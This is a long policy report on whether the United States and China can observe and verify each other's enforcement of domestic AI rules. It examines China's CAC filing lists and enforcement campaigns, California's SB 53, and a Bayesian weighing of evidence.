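# Whether the United States and China can observe each other's enforcement of domestic AI rules

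## What it takes to see another government enforce its AI rules

The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence systems, and AI companies in both countries now face binding rules. China's rules come from the national government, while the main American ones come from individual states, led by California and New York. Neither government has to explain to the other how it applies these rules.

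Officials in Washington who want to know whether Beijing enforces its AI rules can read the Chinese regulations, lists of AI services that regulators have approved, and announcements of penalties. Officials in Beijing can read California's statute, the safety documents that American companies publish under it, and the court records from any lawsuit. Both can also test the other country's AI products. But much of this material comes from the government or company whose conduct is in doubt, and some of it would exist even if no regulator had ever acted.

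Observing another government's enforcement means obtaining any evidence of it, strong or weak. Verifying a claim means checking it without relying on the word of the government or company that makes it. An official who reads a ministry's notice of a fine has observed enforcement, but to verify the fine, the official would need evidence that the ministry does not control, such as the penalised company's accounts. AI enforcement is much harder to verify than to observe because so much of the regulation relies on what companies report about themselves. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on how outsiders could check claims about advanced systems, finds self-reporting requirements in the EU, the United States and China, and says that they do not replace external oversight.

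The wording of a claim also affects whether another government can check it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a joint group of Chinese and Western researchers, examines how governance goals can become "concrete, checkable claims". A government could make "We enforce our AI rules" checkable by citing a specific action, such as "The regulator refused this company's application in March".

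### Rule, compliance, enforcement, outcome

It is easy to confuse whether a government enforces a rule with whether the rule exists, whether companies comply with it, or whether the harm it targets has fallen. One Chinese regulation illustrates the differences. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of public AI services, introduced rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what a user of a video or shopping app sees next.

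China's rule on recommendation algorithms is public, but its text alone did not settle what companies would do. According to a 2025 Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy, many of the provisions were too vague to enforce, including a duty to "actively transmit positive energy". It is hard to say what a company would change to comply with that duty. Other provisions did change products. Platforms added a switch that lets users turn off algorithmic recommendations, but outsiders cannot tell from the switch whether an official ordered it or the platform's lawyers read the text and decided it would cost little to add. Even if the CAC enforced the requirement by inspecting every app and fining each one that lacked the switch, people's feeds would look much as before if hardly anyone used it, and whatever harm the recommendations did would continue.

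A rival government presumably cares most about the harm, but evidence of enforcement helps it predict whether companies will comply when doing so is hard. Companies comply most readily when it is easy, as publishing a safety document is today. Whether a developer would obey a rule that delayed a valuable product depends a good deal on whether it expects its government to act, and past enforcement is evidence of that.

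Most research on verification does not address how one government could observe another's enforcement of its domestic AI rules. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide an international AI agreement into its rules, the institutions that enforce them, and the technical mechanisms that check compliance, such as chip tracking and on-site inspection. They study only the technical mechanisms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also covers agreements between countries and leaves out domestic regulation. Its standard, that a mechanism should make it difficult to lie without getting caught, applies reasonably well to domestic enforcement too. Technical methods of this kind can find a large data centre, but satellites cannot detect a regulator rejecting an application in an office.

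### The two systems

China has something close to a licensing system. Since 2023, companies have in many cases had to complete a filing with the CAC, including a security assessment, before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public. Sheehan's *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026) reports that a model must answer thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics and get at least 90 percent "correct", and that developers screen their training data in a similar way. Later rules cover the labelling of AI-generated content and psychological harm to users. Many other bodies share responsibility for AI with the CAC. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists industry, planning, science, foreign affairs, security and police ministries, as well as the military, and concludes that Beijing still has no body with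 clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risk. An American worried about AI help with biological weapons therefore has no single Chinese enforcer to watch.

As of December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. Its binding rules for the most advanced models are state laws that rely on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish safety documents and report certain incidents to the state, but not to get permission before releasing a model. New York has its own frontier model law, the RAISE Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills in Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. One of them,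 the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, which is the closest any of them comes to the Chinese arrangement.

An observer can hope to see more under a licensing system, because the regulator is constantly approving, refusing or delaying services. Under a disclosure system, companies publish documents, and enforcement becomes visible only when a state acts against a company whose document is missing or false. In a year when every company publishes on time, the public record might look the same from Beijing whether California is ready to sue violators or is neglecting the law.

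### Whether domestic rules can work as a signal

If the United States and China can see each other enforce their AI rules, they might be able to restrain themselves without a treaty. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks that binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country can still act to reduce the risks because it believes its own security requires that, "regardless of what the other does". Some people would go further and argue that if each government can see the other's rules at work, the two sets of domestic rules might function as an unspoken bargain, in which each side keeps its own rules partly because it sees the other doing the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) traces the idea of restraint without a treaty back to Schelling and Halperin, who in 1961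 defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies, which can include restraint without a signed agreement.

The bargain fails if neither side can see whether the other is enforcing its rules. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. Sheehan similarly argues that leaders with no information about the other country's tests and guardrails will assume that it has none and is racing.

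Such beliefs already seem to shape the rules. In May 2026 President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony, saying that America was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Two weeks later, Sheehan recounts, he signed a slimmer version with voluntary government testing thirty days before a model's release, instead of the ninety in the earlier draft. Trump has continued to argue that regulation would help China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). In China, while regulators were softening their generative AI rules in 2023, a similar argument circulated in policy circles as the slogan that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats both countries as examples of lowered standards, which a shortage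 of verified rules helps to cause. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the general pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which everyone professes support for responsible AI while the race keeps postponing actual constraints. Good evidence that the rival's companies also carry a regulatory burden would somewhat weaken these arguments.

The evidence also has to come in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that reciprocal restraint works only if each country can still respond when the other secretly pulls ahead. A penalty notice that appears a year after the offence may be strong evidence of enforcement but come too late for the other country to respond.

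The opposing view is that a rival can learn nothing from rules a country adopts for its own reasons, and the Chinese record offers considerable support for it. The Carnegie history attributes the swings in Chinese AI policy between 2017 and 2025 mainly to domestic conditions, with the Communist Party tightening control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosening it when it feels behind. The CAC's first draft of the generative AI rules, in April 2023, required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no company could have achieved. The final text in July was milder, after Chinese scholars and companies had pushed back and while the economy was weak. Nothing in that sequence was a message to Washington. In the United States, the California legislature, which passed SB 53, does not speak for the federal government. At the launch of a White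 House accord with AI companies in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with those companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. A Chinese analyst would therefore be wrong to read SB 53 as a sign of restraint by Washington.

Foreign observers may not accept even a public call for restraint as sincere. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay that favoured slowing AI development and called for tighter controls on chip exports to China. China's foreign ministry called it fearmongering, and the state-run *Global Times* described it as a Cold War script. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2026) found that, outside official statements, much of the Chinese tech and policy community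 was sceptical of the idea but did not reject it. Many sceptics doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible. The essay was a company's proposal with no legal force, so the parallel with government rules is loose, but the reaction suggests that readers in a rival capital consider the motive first.

The disagreement depends largely on what the official needs to know. The objection is right if the question is whether Beijing or Washington would hold back for the other's sake, because domestic rules reveal very little about that. But an official may only need to know whether a country's AI companies face a constraint they cannot ignore, and the government's motive matters much less for that. A domestic motive might even be reassuring, since a government that tests chatbots to protect its own hold on power will not stop because talks with a rival broke down. It could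 still stop because its economy weakened, as the Carnegie history suggests.

A constraint on AI reassures a rival only if it addresses the danger the rival is worried about. Neither testing a chatbot's answers on forbidden political topics nor requiring companies to publish a safety document slows the training of a more dangerous model. Hashim and colleagues describe another of the three congressional bills, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, as the first to address the pace of development directly, but it is not law. Sheehan points out that China largely caught up with American AI while it had the world's most burdensome AI regulations. Strict enforcement of the current rules would therefore show that a government can hold its AI companies to a rule, but would not prove that it is holding AI back.

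### Four questions for a piece of evidence

Any particular item, whether a list or a fine or a company report, can go through the same four questions:

1. What does the government or company release?
2. Who produced it?
3. Can an outsider check it?
4. Would it look the same if nobody enforced the rule?

Sometimes one government cannot assess another's enforcement because the rules have not been published. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the following month that the White House had not released the text. American officials may be testing models carefully under that framework, but Beijing has no document from which to judge whether they are.

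Who produces the evidence matters because a party with a stake in the answer chooses what to include. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the September accord, under which six American companies accepted commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as voluntary. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An outside audit is better evidence than a company's own statement, but the company still hires the auditor. Because the accord is voluntary, an audit under it would also be evidence of what companies do and only indirectly of what the government would make them do.

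Whether an outsider can check enforcement depends more on what is being checked than on the country. Anyone with access to a Chinese chatbot can ask it about a forbidden subject and see how it responds, but no outsider can rerun the security assessment the company went through before launch.

The question that matters most in judging enforcement, and the one people most often skip, is how things would look without it. Sheehan reports that in the early period of China's generative AI rules, some companies waited several months for regulators to let them launch, while others looked at the requirements and moved to industrial uses of AI. A company with a finished chatbot and impatient investors has little reason to wait for months if launching without approval carries no penalty, so the waiting is fairly strong evidence of enforcement. The moves to industrial AI are weaker evidence, since low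 demand or a shortage of chips could have caused some of them anyway.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Write R for "the government really enforces the rule" and E for a piece of evidence. Then

P(R given E) = P(E given R) × P(R) / [P(E given R) × P(R) + P(E given not R) × P(not R)]

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose the official starts out 50% confident that the other government enforces its AI rules, then reads a ministry's statement that it takes AI safety seriously. A government that enforces its rules would almost certainly issue such a statement (probability 0.95), but one that doesn't would very probably issue it too (0.90). The official's confidence rises only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. Now suppose the official instead reads a named company's complaint, with documents,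 that the regulator blocked its product. Such complaints are uncommon even under real enforcement (0.30), but they would be very rare without it (0.03). The official's confidence rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.03), or about 91%.

| Evidence | Probability if the rule is enforced | Probability if it is not | Belief if the evidence appears | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official statement | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |
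| Documented complaint of a blocked product | 0.30 | 0.03 | 91% | 42% |

The value of each kind of evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is about 1.06 for the statement and 10 for the complaint. How often the evidence turns up under real enforcement is a poor guide to its value. As the last column shows, when no complaint appears, belief that enforcement is real falls only from 50% to 42%, because most enforcement would not have led to a public complaint. An official who hears nothing of blocked products therefore has only weak evidence that the regulator is not enforcing its rules.

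Weak evidence adds up slowly. It would take 43 statements to match one documented complaint, and only if the statements were independent of each other, which statements from one ministry are not. The effect of a complaint also depends on an official's initial confidence. The same complaint that raises an undecided official's confidence to 91% would raise it to only about 53% for an official who starts at 10%, as a strong sceptic in either capital might.

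The ratio can also change once a government knows what its rival is looking for. A government that wants to seem strict could arrange for a company to complain, or fine a firm it meant to punish for something else. If that became common enough to raise the 0.03 to 0.20, the same complaint would raise an undecided official's estimate from 50% to only 60%.

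## China's published lists of approved AI services

About every two months, the CAC announces how many more generative AI services have completed its filing procedure and adds them to a list on its website. An American official looking for signs of Chinese enforcement would naturally start with this list, because it is public and every company on it had to deal with a regulator to be included. Its value as evidence depends on what officials do before listing a service and how much of that outsiders can later determine.

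### From application to published entry

The legal basis is the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023) of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which English-language writers call the Interim Measures. The CAC issued them with the agreement of six other national bodies, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, writes in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that in practice this generally covers any chatbot or image generator that the public can use. Bit Wise reviewed the Chinese policy documents and, between April and June 2024, interviewed several lawyers who had taken AI companies through the procedure.

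Article 17 does not mention government testing. Its filing requirement refers to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a provider file up to ten working days after it starts offering a service. On that reading, a filing is only a notification. Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese AI policy, cited lawyers who had seen it work roughly that way, with firms registering their assessments at local CAC offices. Sheehan concluded instead that regulators ran the procedure like a licence, withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise mostly described something closer to Sheehan's version. One of them said practice differed from the text because it had started first, and that law-making might follow.

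The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, also describes a test that a company can fail. A Guangzhou company that has built a chatbot for the public reports to the provincial CAC office, which gives it a filing form. The company then runs its own security assessment and prepares the assessment report, service agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It must also describe its training data and how it moderates content.

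Under the guide, the company provides two kinds of test account for the model in addition to the paperwork, one with the company's additional content filters on and one with them off. The unfiltered account presumably lets officials see what the model would produce if a user got around the filters.

The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the chatbot. If it is not satisfied, the company revises the documents or the model in response to the office's feedback and resubmits. Once satisfied, the office passes the case to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and makes its own technical assessment. If the company passes, it receives a filing number; otherwise it must file again. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about the testing. Some said provincial offices run their own tests, while others said they only forward documents to Beijing. A few lawyers said the CAC had hired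 outside agencies to do the testing, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones.

The public learns very little of this. The CAC released the first list on 2 April 2024. Each entry gave the model's name, the entity that filed it, the territory and a number, according to DataGuidance's *China*, a note in a legal database. *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, by the consultancy Trivium China, collects every field the CAC had released by April 2025 and also includes the approval date. One filing number, Beijing-MathGPT-20231016, belongs to a mathematics model from the education company TAL and seems to consist of a place, a name and a date.

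The published entries do not include the questions officials asked, the model's score, the version they tested or any conditions they attached. The regulator does not publish the company's assessment report. The CAC releases only successful filings, so a reader cannot tell how many applications it has sent back or is still reviewing. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail because it can always adjust the model and try again, though some might repeat this process for a long time. Under such a system, a strict regulator would cause long delays but issue hardly any final refusals.

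Outsiders can at least read the standard that companies have to meet. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In an introductory note, CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. The test results would largely resolve that doubt, but only the CAC and the companies have them.

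### Filing, registration and the older algorithm registry

China runs three procedures whose names are easy to confuse, especially in English translation. This report uses "filing" (*bei'an*) for the full procedure, which includes a security assessment, and "registration" (*dengji*) for the lighter one, which covers applications that call an already filed model. Bit Wise and the Beijing city government's English website both call the full procedure "registration". The third procedure, the older algorithm registry, began with the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, and regulators soon extended it to "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

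| | Older algorithm registry | Filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who goes through it | Providers of recommendation and deep synthesis algorithms that could influence the public | Providers of many public generative AI services | Providers of applications that call a filed model |
| Who handles it | The CAC, through an online system | The provincial CAC office, then the national CAC | The local CAC office |
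| Assessment report | The company's self-assessment of its algorithm | The company's security assessment | None |
| What the provider receives | An algorithm filing number | A filing number | A launch number |

A Chinese product's "registration" does not necessarily prove that the government has tested it. The lawyers told Bit Wise that the older registry is largely a formality, while filing a generative AI service is much harder and involves several rounds of direct testing. Many products appear only in the older registry, and others appear there more than once. Baidu, the search company, has one record for the consumer app and website versions of its ERNIE model and another for the version it offers to business clients.

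The older registry has the easier procedure but produces the fuller public record. According to the Guangzhou guide, a company in that registry has to publish an account of how its algorithm works and what it is for. A filing involves months of testing, but the company's public entry is only one line in a table.

### How fast the list has grown

By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed a filing, 238 of them during that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. The total was 346 at the end of March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), and 748 at the end of that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

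Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* reported 48 new filings in the first notice of 2026, and Digital Policy Alert reported 72 in the next. The pace then increased, with the business news outlet Yicai reporting 120 new filings for May and June in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and 124 for July and August in *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The latest figures are on the regulator's own site, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November that put the total at 1,245 filings and 955 registrations.

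| Up to | New filings | Total filings | New registrations | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 238 (in 2024) | 302 | | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 446 (in 2025) | 748 | 330 (in 2025) | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 48 | 796 | 46 | 481 |
| 30 April 2026 | 72 | 868 | 49 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 120 | 988 | 68 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

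(The filing total for April and the registration totals for February and April are sums of the announced additions.)

The CAC completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, and the monthly rate nearly tripled between the start of the year and the autumn. These figures don't show whether the regulator is extending its reach, because the CAC publishes the number of approvals but not the number of applications or the share that pass. To use hypothetical applicant numbers, the 133 filings of September and October could have come from 140 applicants with a 95% pass rate, which would make the review look like a formality, or from 665 applicants with a 20% pass rate, which would make it look severe.

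The faster approvals could be the result of a larger staff or easier tests. There is some reason to suspect easier tests. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize" the filing of large models and reduce companies' compliance costs. One of Bit Wise's lawyers had also heard that the agency could not keep up and was thinking of reserving the thorough procedure for riskier models. Nothing published shows whether it did so.

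Every total in the table equals the previous total plus the new filings. Article 17 provides for companies to cancel filings as well as make them, and it would be surprising if none of several hundred chatbots had closed since 2024. The 1,245 is therefore almost certainly a count of all filings ever completed, and some of those services may no longer exist. A withdrawn approval would be among the better evidence of enforcement the CAC could offer, but the total would not show it.

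### Six thousand records

Because the lists are public, outsiders can at least analyse them. *China's AI Landscape*, by Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, examines more than 6,000 records dating up to November 2025, combining two datasets. One covers generative AI services, both newly developed models and deployments of existing ones, and shows who built what, where and when. The other comes from the deep synthesis part of the older registry, which Qian used to see what kinds of product the leading developers were working on. Qian left out the records on recommendation algorithms.

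The study was about the industry, and it mainly disputed the picture of Chinese AI as a centrally planned race. It found that private companies had dominated both development and deployment since 2023. State-owned firms had a secondary role, with three models from China Mobile, five from China Telecom and seven from the IT group Inspur. Most leading developers were building specialised products for particular markets, and few were concentrating on ever larger general-purpose models. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang together accounted for more than 80% of the activity.

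At most about one in eight of the 6,000 records can represent a service that went through the full procedure, because the CAC had completed 748 filings by the end of 2025, a month after Qian's data end. Most of the rest come from the older registry. Qian also warns that the datasets are not perfectly clean and may have gaps.

Three of the study's limits come from the system itself, and they matter more for judging enforcement than the errors do.

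An outsider usually can't tell from the registry when a company has replaced the model behind a service, because a developer files once for a family of models and later versions usually add no entry. In 2025 Alibaba released several models in its Qwen series and the startup Moonshot released several in its Kimi series, but the registry still had one entry for each series. The public record does sometimes show other kinds of changes. The November notice counted one changed filing, and a headline alongside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reported that Apple had completed a filing to extend its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops.

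Much Chinese AI also falls outside the rules. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Internal corporate systems, military research and services that operate only overseas therefore do not appear on the lists. A laboratory could train a model far more capable than any listed and use it internally for a year without making the lists incomplete or incorrect.

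Qian estimates that the procedure takes two to five months, so the dates in the records are about three months behind events. The CAC's publishing schedule can add to this delay. A service that completed its filing on 1 September 2026 would have appeared in a national notice on 20 November, eighty days later, although provincial offices often announce their own additions sooner.

Local subsidies distort the counts further. Dozens of cities in the five leading places pay companies a one-time reward of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. For comparison, the developer MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 on rented computing power to train its M1 model. These rewards give companies good reason to file lightly modified copies of other companies' models. Trivium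 found 971 records with "large model" in the name and guessed that most were probably lightly adapted versions of models such as DeepSeek, Qwen or Meta's Llama.

Local governments also gain from high numbers. The Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) presented the city's 200-odd filings, about 30% of the national total, as an achievement. By 28 October the city had 325, according to Beijing Daily's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The districts that pay rewards for approvals are not the CAC offices that run the tests, and the national CAC reviews each filing again, so this does not prove that anyone lowers the standard. But the first round of testing takes place in provinces whose other officials want as many approvals as possible.

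### What a filing number can prove

The CAC compiles the list, so an American official using it to judge the CAC's diligence would be relying on the CAC's own account. This is a minor problem for establishing that a service completed a filing, because the company named in each entry knows whether the entry is true, and the regulator would gain almost nothing by inventing approvals.

An outsider can also check the list against the market. The CAC requires live services to display, prominently or on the product's detail page, the name of the model they use and its filing or launch number. Anyone who can open a Chinese app can look for the number, find it on the list and see whether the model and the company match. An app with no number, or with another company's, is a visible breach unless the rules don't cover it. (What the CAC does about unfiled services is a matter of its penalties.)

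An embassy could verify compliance by checking a large enough random sample of Chinese AI services for valid numbers. If 1% of services lacked one, a sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of including none of them. Finding none would therefore be fairly good evidence that fewer than 1% of services are in breach. The sample would have to come from somewhere other than the CAC's list, such as app-store rankings, because every service on the list has a number by definition.

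But even a clean sample would show only that companies comply. A company that receives 5 million yuan for a filing might well file even if the CAC never punished anyone. Without enforcement the list would probably be shorter but not empty, and an outsider cannot tell how much shorter.

It is much harder to judge whether the test itself is strict, as the case of DeepSeek shows. DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025 to worldwide attention. In April, Xinhua confirmed that DeepSeek had completed a filing. Qian's data list R1 and the earlier V3 under a single "DeepSeek" entry, which dates from the first filing. The V3.1 and V3.2 models, released later in 2025, added nothing to that entry. Trivium counts three DeepSeek records, but its count also includes the older registry.

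An official in Washington can conclude from that entry that DeepSeek went through the procedure once, but not which model the CAC tested or whether it examined R1 before millions of people began to use it. Bit Wise heard that the CAC stays in touch with providers after launch, much as it does with ordinary online platforms. Officials may well have looked at R1 privately, but the entry would not show it.

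Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lax regulator would certainly have approved DeepSeek (probability 1) and a strict one would almost certainly have done so eventually (0.95), because a company can keep revising its model until it passes. By Bayes' rule, an official who starts out 50% confident that the test is strict should be about 49% confident after seeing the entry (0.95 / (0.95 + 1)), so the approval is very slight evidence of a lax test.

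Gaps in the list are more informative than its entries. If a well-known company has a finished chatbot but no filing for many months, a strict test is one of the likelier explanations. The Chinese technology outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 large models and that only around 45% had completed a filing. Bit Wise cautions against treating the rest as failures, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and might never have meant to launch them. Even if all 60 were unfiled, so were about 108 others. Some of those may have been waiting for approval, and some developers may have chosen to sell to businesses or launch abroad. Few people outside China have repeated the estimate for the much larger market of 2026.

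Deployments of existing models surged in the records about three months after R1 came out, and newly developed models surged about six months after. Building a new model takes time, but connecting an app to a finished one can take days. Companies were rushing to connect their apps, so the three-month gap suggests that many were waiting for officials. This is probably the best evidence in the data that the procedure delays companies. It doesn't show that officials tested the services carefully, because a regulator that struggled to keep up with applications would have had a long queue even if it barely looked at them.

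### The lack of an American equivalent

The Chinese lists have these gaps, but no American authority publishes anything comparable. Trivium calls the existence of the data "pretty incredible" and asks readers to imagine a definitive list of every public generative algorithm in the United States. A Chinese analyst who wanted to know how many AI services Americans can use, who runs them and when each one started would have to piece it together from company websites and app stores. SB 53 would not help much, because it covers only frontier models and does not require state approval, so a state would have no approvals to list. The Chinese records, by contrast, include specialised models such as a civil engineering model from Tongji University and a legal model that a government centre in Guangxi built for dealings with Southeast Asia.

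The strongest argument for the lists is that they contain so many specific claims. The CAC has published more than a thousand statements that a particular company completed a filing for a particular model on a particular date, and these can be checked at least in part. The regular notices also give foreign observers a baseline. If Beijing stopped approving chatbots during a political scare, or approved a thousand in a month with little scrutiny, the next notice would probably show the change within weeks.

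The Chinese lists are broad but give little detail. The entry for the country's most capable chatbot has the same few fields as the entry for a hospital's question-answering assistant, and neither describes what the model can do. Publishing the test results might not give American officials the information they most want, either. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the tests would mainly concern content security, meaning control over what a chatbot says. The lists don't show whether the CAC also checks if a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

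## China's published penalties and enforcement campaigns

The CAC's lists include only services that have passed its review, so a foreign official has to look at the penalties it announces to see how it treats rule-breakers. On 2 September 2026 the CAC reported that, in a national campaign against the misuse of AI, the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. These totals give much less information about what the regulator does to AI companies, though they suggest that it is busy.

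### How a campaign runs

Chinese regulators enforce many rules through campaigns, which are short drives against selected violations that they announce in advance and sum up afterwards. The AI campaign belongs to Qinglang ("clear and bright"), a series that The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* describes as annual. China Daily (2025) described the previous year's campaign as a three-month drive in two phases, the first against illegal AI applications and the second against people who used AI to impersonate others or to spread rumours and pornography.

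The CAC announced the four-month campaign of 2026 on 30 April with a list of fourteen problems. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action* gives the list in English. Seven of the problems concerned AI services: models without a required filing, weak content filters, unsafe training data, "data poisoning" (planting material so that models will repeat it), missing labels, illegal uses such as cyberattacks, and lax security on sites that host open-source models. The other seven concerned what people publish with AI, such as fake disaster footage, cloned celebrity voices and violent cartoons for children.

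After the announcement, the platforms do most of the work. The CAC told its local offices to supervise the companies in their territory while the companies inspected themselves and corrected what they found. According to its account of the first stage, published in full by Xinhua as *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), Jiangsu asked the public to report five kinds of violation, while Guangdong combined technical sweeps with manual checks, site visits and summonses. Huawei added a check for filings and labels to its app store, so a developer without a filing could lose access to Huawei's customers without hearing from an official.

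The CAC published its tally for the first stage on 6 July and its tally for the second on 2 September, within days of the end of the four-month period.

Advance notice makes a campaign harder to judge from outside. A company that reads the list in April and then files for registration has complied because of the campaign, but there is no penalty to record it. The lists of approved services may show some of this effect. The number of new registrations more than tripled between early summer and autumn. Developers rushing to comply, a boom in new AI apps, or faster processing of registrations could each explain the increase, and no published information distinguishes between them.

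### What the September figures count

Liu (2026), in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作*, reproduced the CAC's notice of 2 September for the state news site China.com.cn. The notice's figures must cover the second stage alone, because its 5.61 million items are fewer than the more than 6 million the CAC had already reported in July. *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026), from the Guangzhou outlet Yangcheng Pai, mistakes the 5.61 million for the total since the campaign began. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026) sets the two stages side by side.

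The CAC has published similar tallies for other drives:

| Drive | Items removed | Accounts | AI products, websites and apps | Items per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 campaign, first phase | over 960,000 | nearly 3,700 | over 3,500 | about 260 |
| Unlabelled AI content, February 2026 | over 543,000 | 13,421 | not given | about 40 |
| 2026 campaign, first stage | over 6 million | over 26,000 | over 14,000 | about 230 |
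| 2026 campaign, second stage | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 | over 2,400 | about 115 |
| AI impersonation of public figures, November 2026 | over 47,000 | 3,961 | not given | about 12 |

The 2025 figures come from MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025), the February figures from TechNode (2026), and the November figures from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *网信部门从严查处利用AI技术假冒仿冒公众人物问题* (2026). The last column is calculated by division. Its values range from 12 to 260, which is a reason to doubt that an "item" means the same thing in every campaign.

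The CAC does not define an item. It could be a video, a comment, or a copy of either, so ten thousand reposts of a fake earthquake clip might count as one item or as ten thousand. In the notice, the CAC describes urging platforms to clear the material rather than deleting it itself, so the 5.61 million is presumably the sum of what Douyin, Weibo and other platforms reported about their own moderation. Platforms delete a lot of such content in any ordinary month, and without a figure for the months before the campaign, outsiders cannot tell how many of the deletions it caused.

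As with filings, the CAC gives no total for the offending material on Chinese platforms that summer, so the 5.61 million could be nearly all of it or a small fraction.

A July 2026 notice on staged short videos, which Xinhua republished, shows that the CAC's actions against accounts ranged from posting bans to closure. The September and November notices use the stock phrase that accounts were dealt with "according to law and agreement". "Agreement" most naturally refers to the platform's terms of service, so some of the 49,000 may be customers whom a company removed under its contract, with no state penalty.

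The count of websites and apps is the most relevant to AI companies, and the July figure of 14,000 matters more than the September one because the first stage targeted AI services. At the end of June, the CAC's lists held fewer than 1,600 services, so even if it had acted against all of them, more than 12,000 of the 14,000 products would not have had their own entries. The July count includes "agents", small custom chatbots that users build on someone else's platform, and these may well make up most of it. The CAC did not say how many of the 14,000 were services that should have filed but hadn't, and a foreign reader could have learned more about the filing rule from that figure than from all the others.

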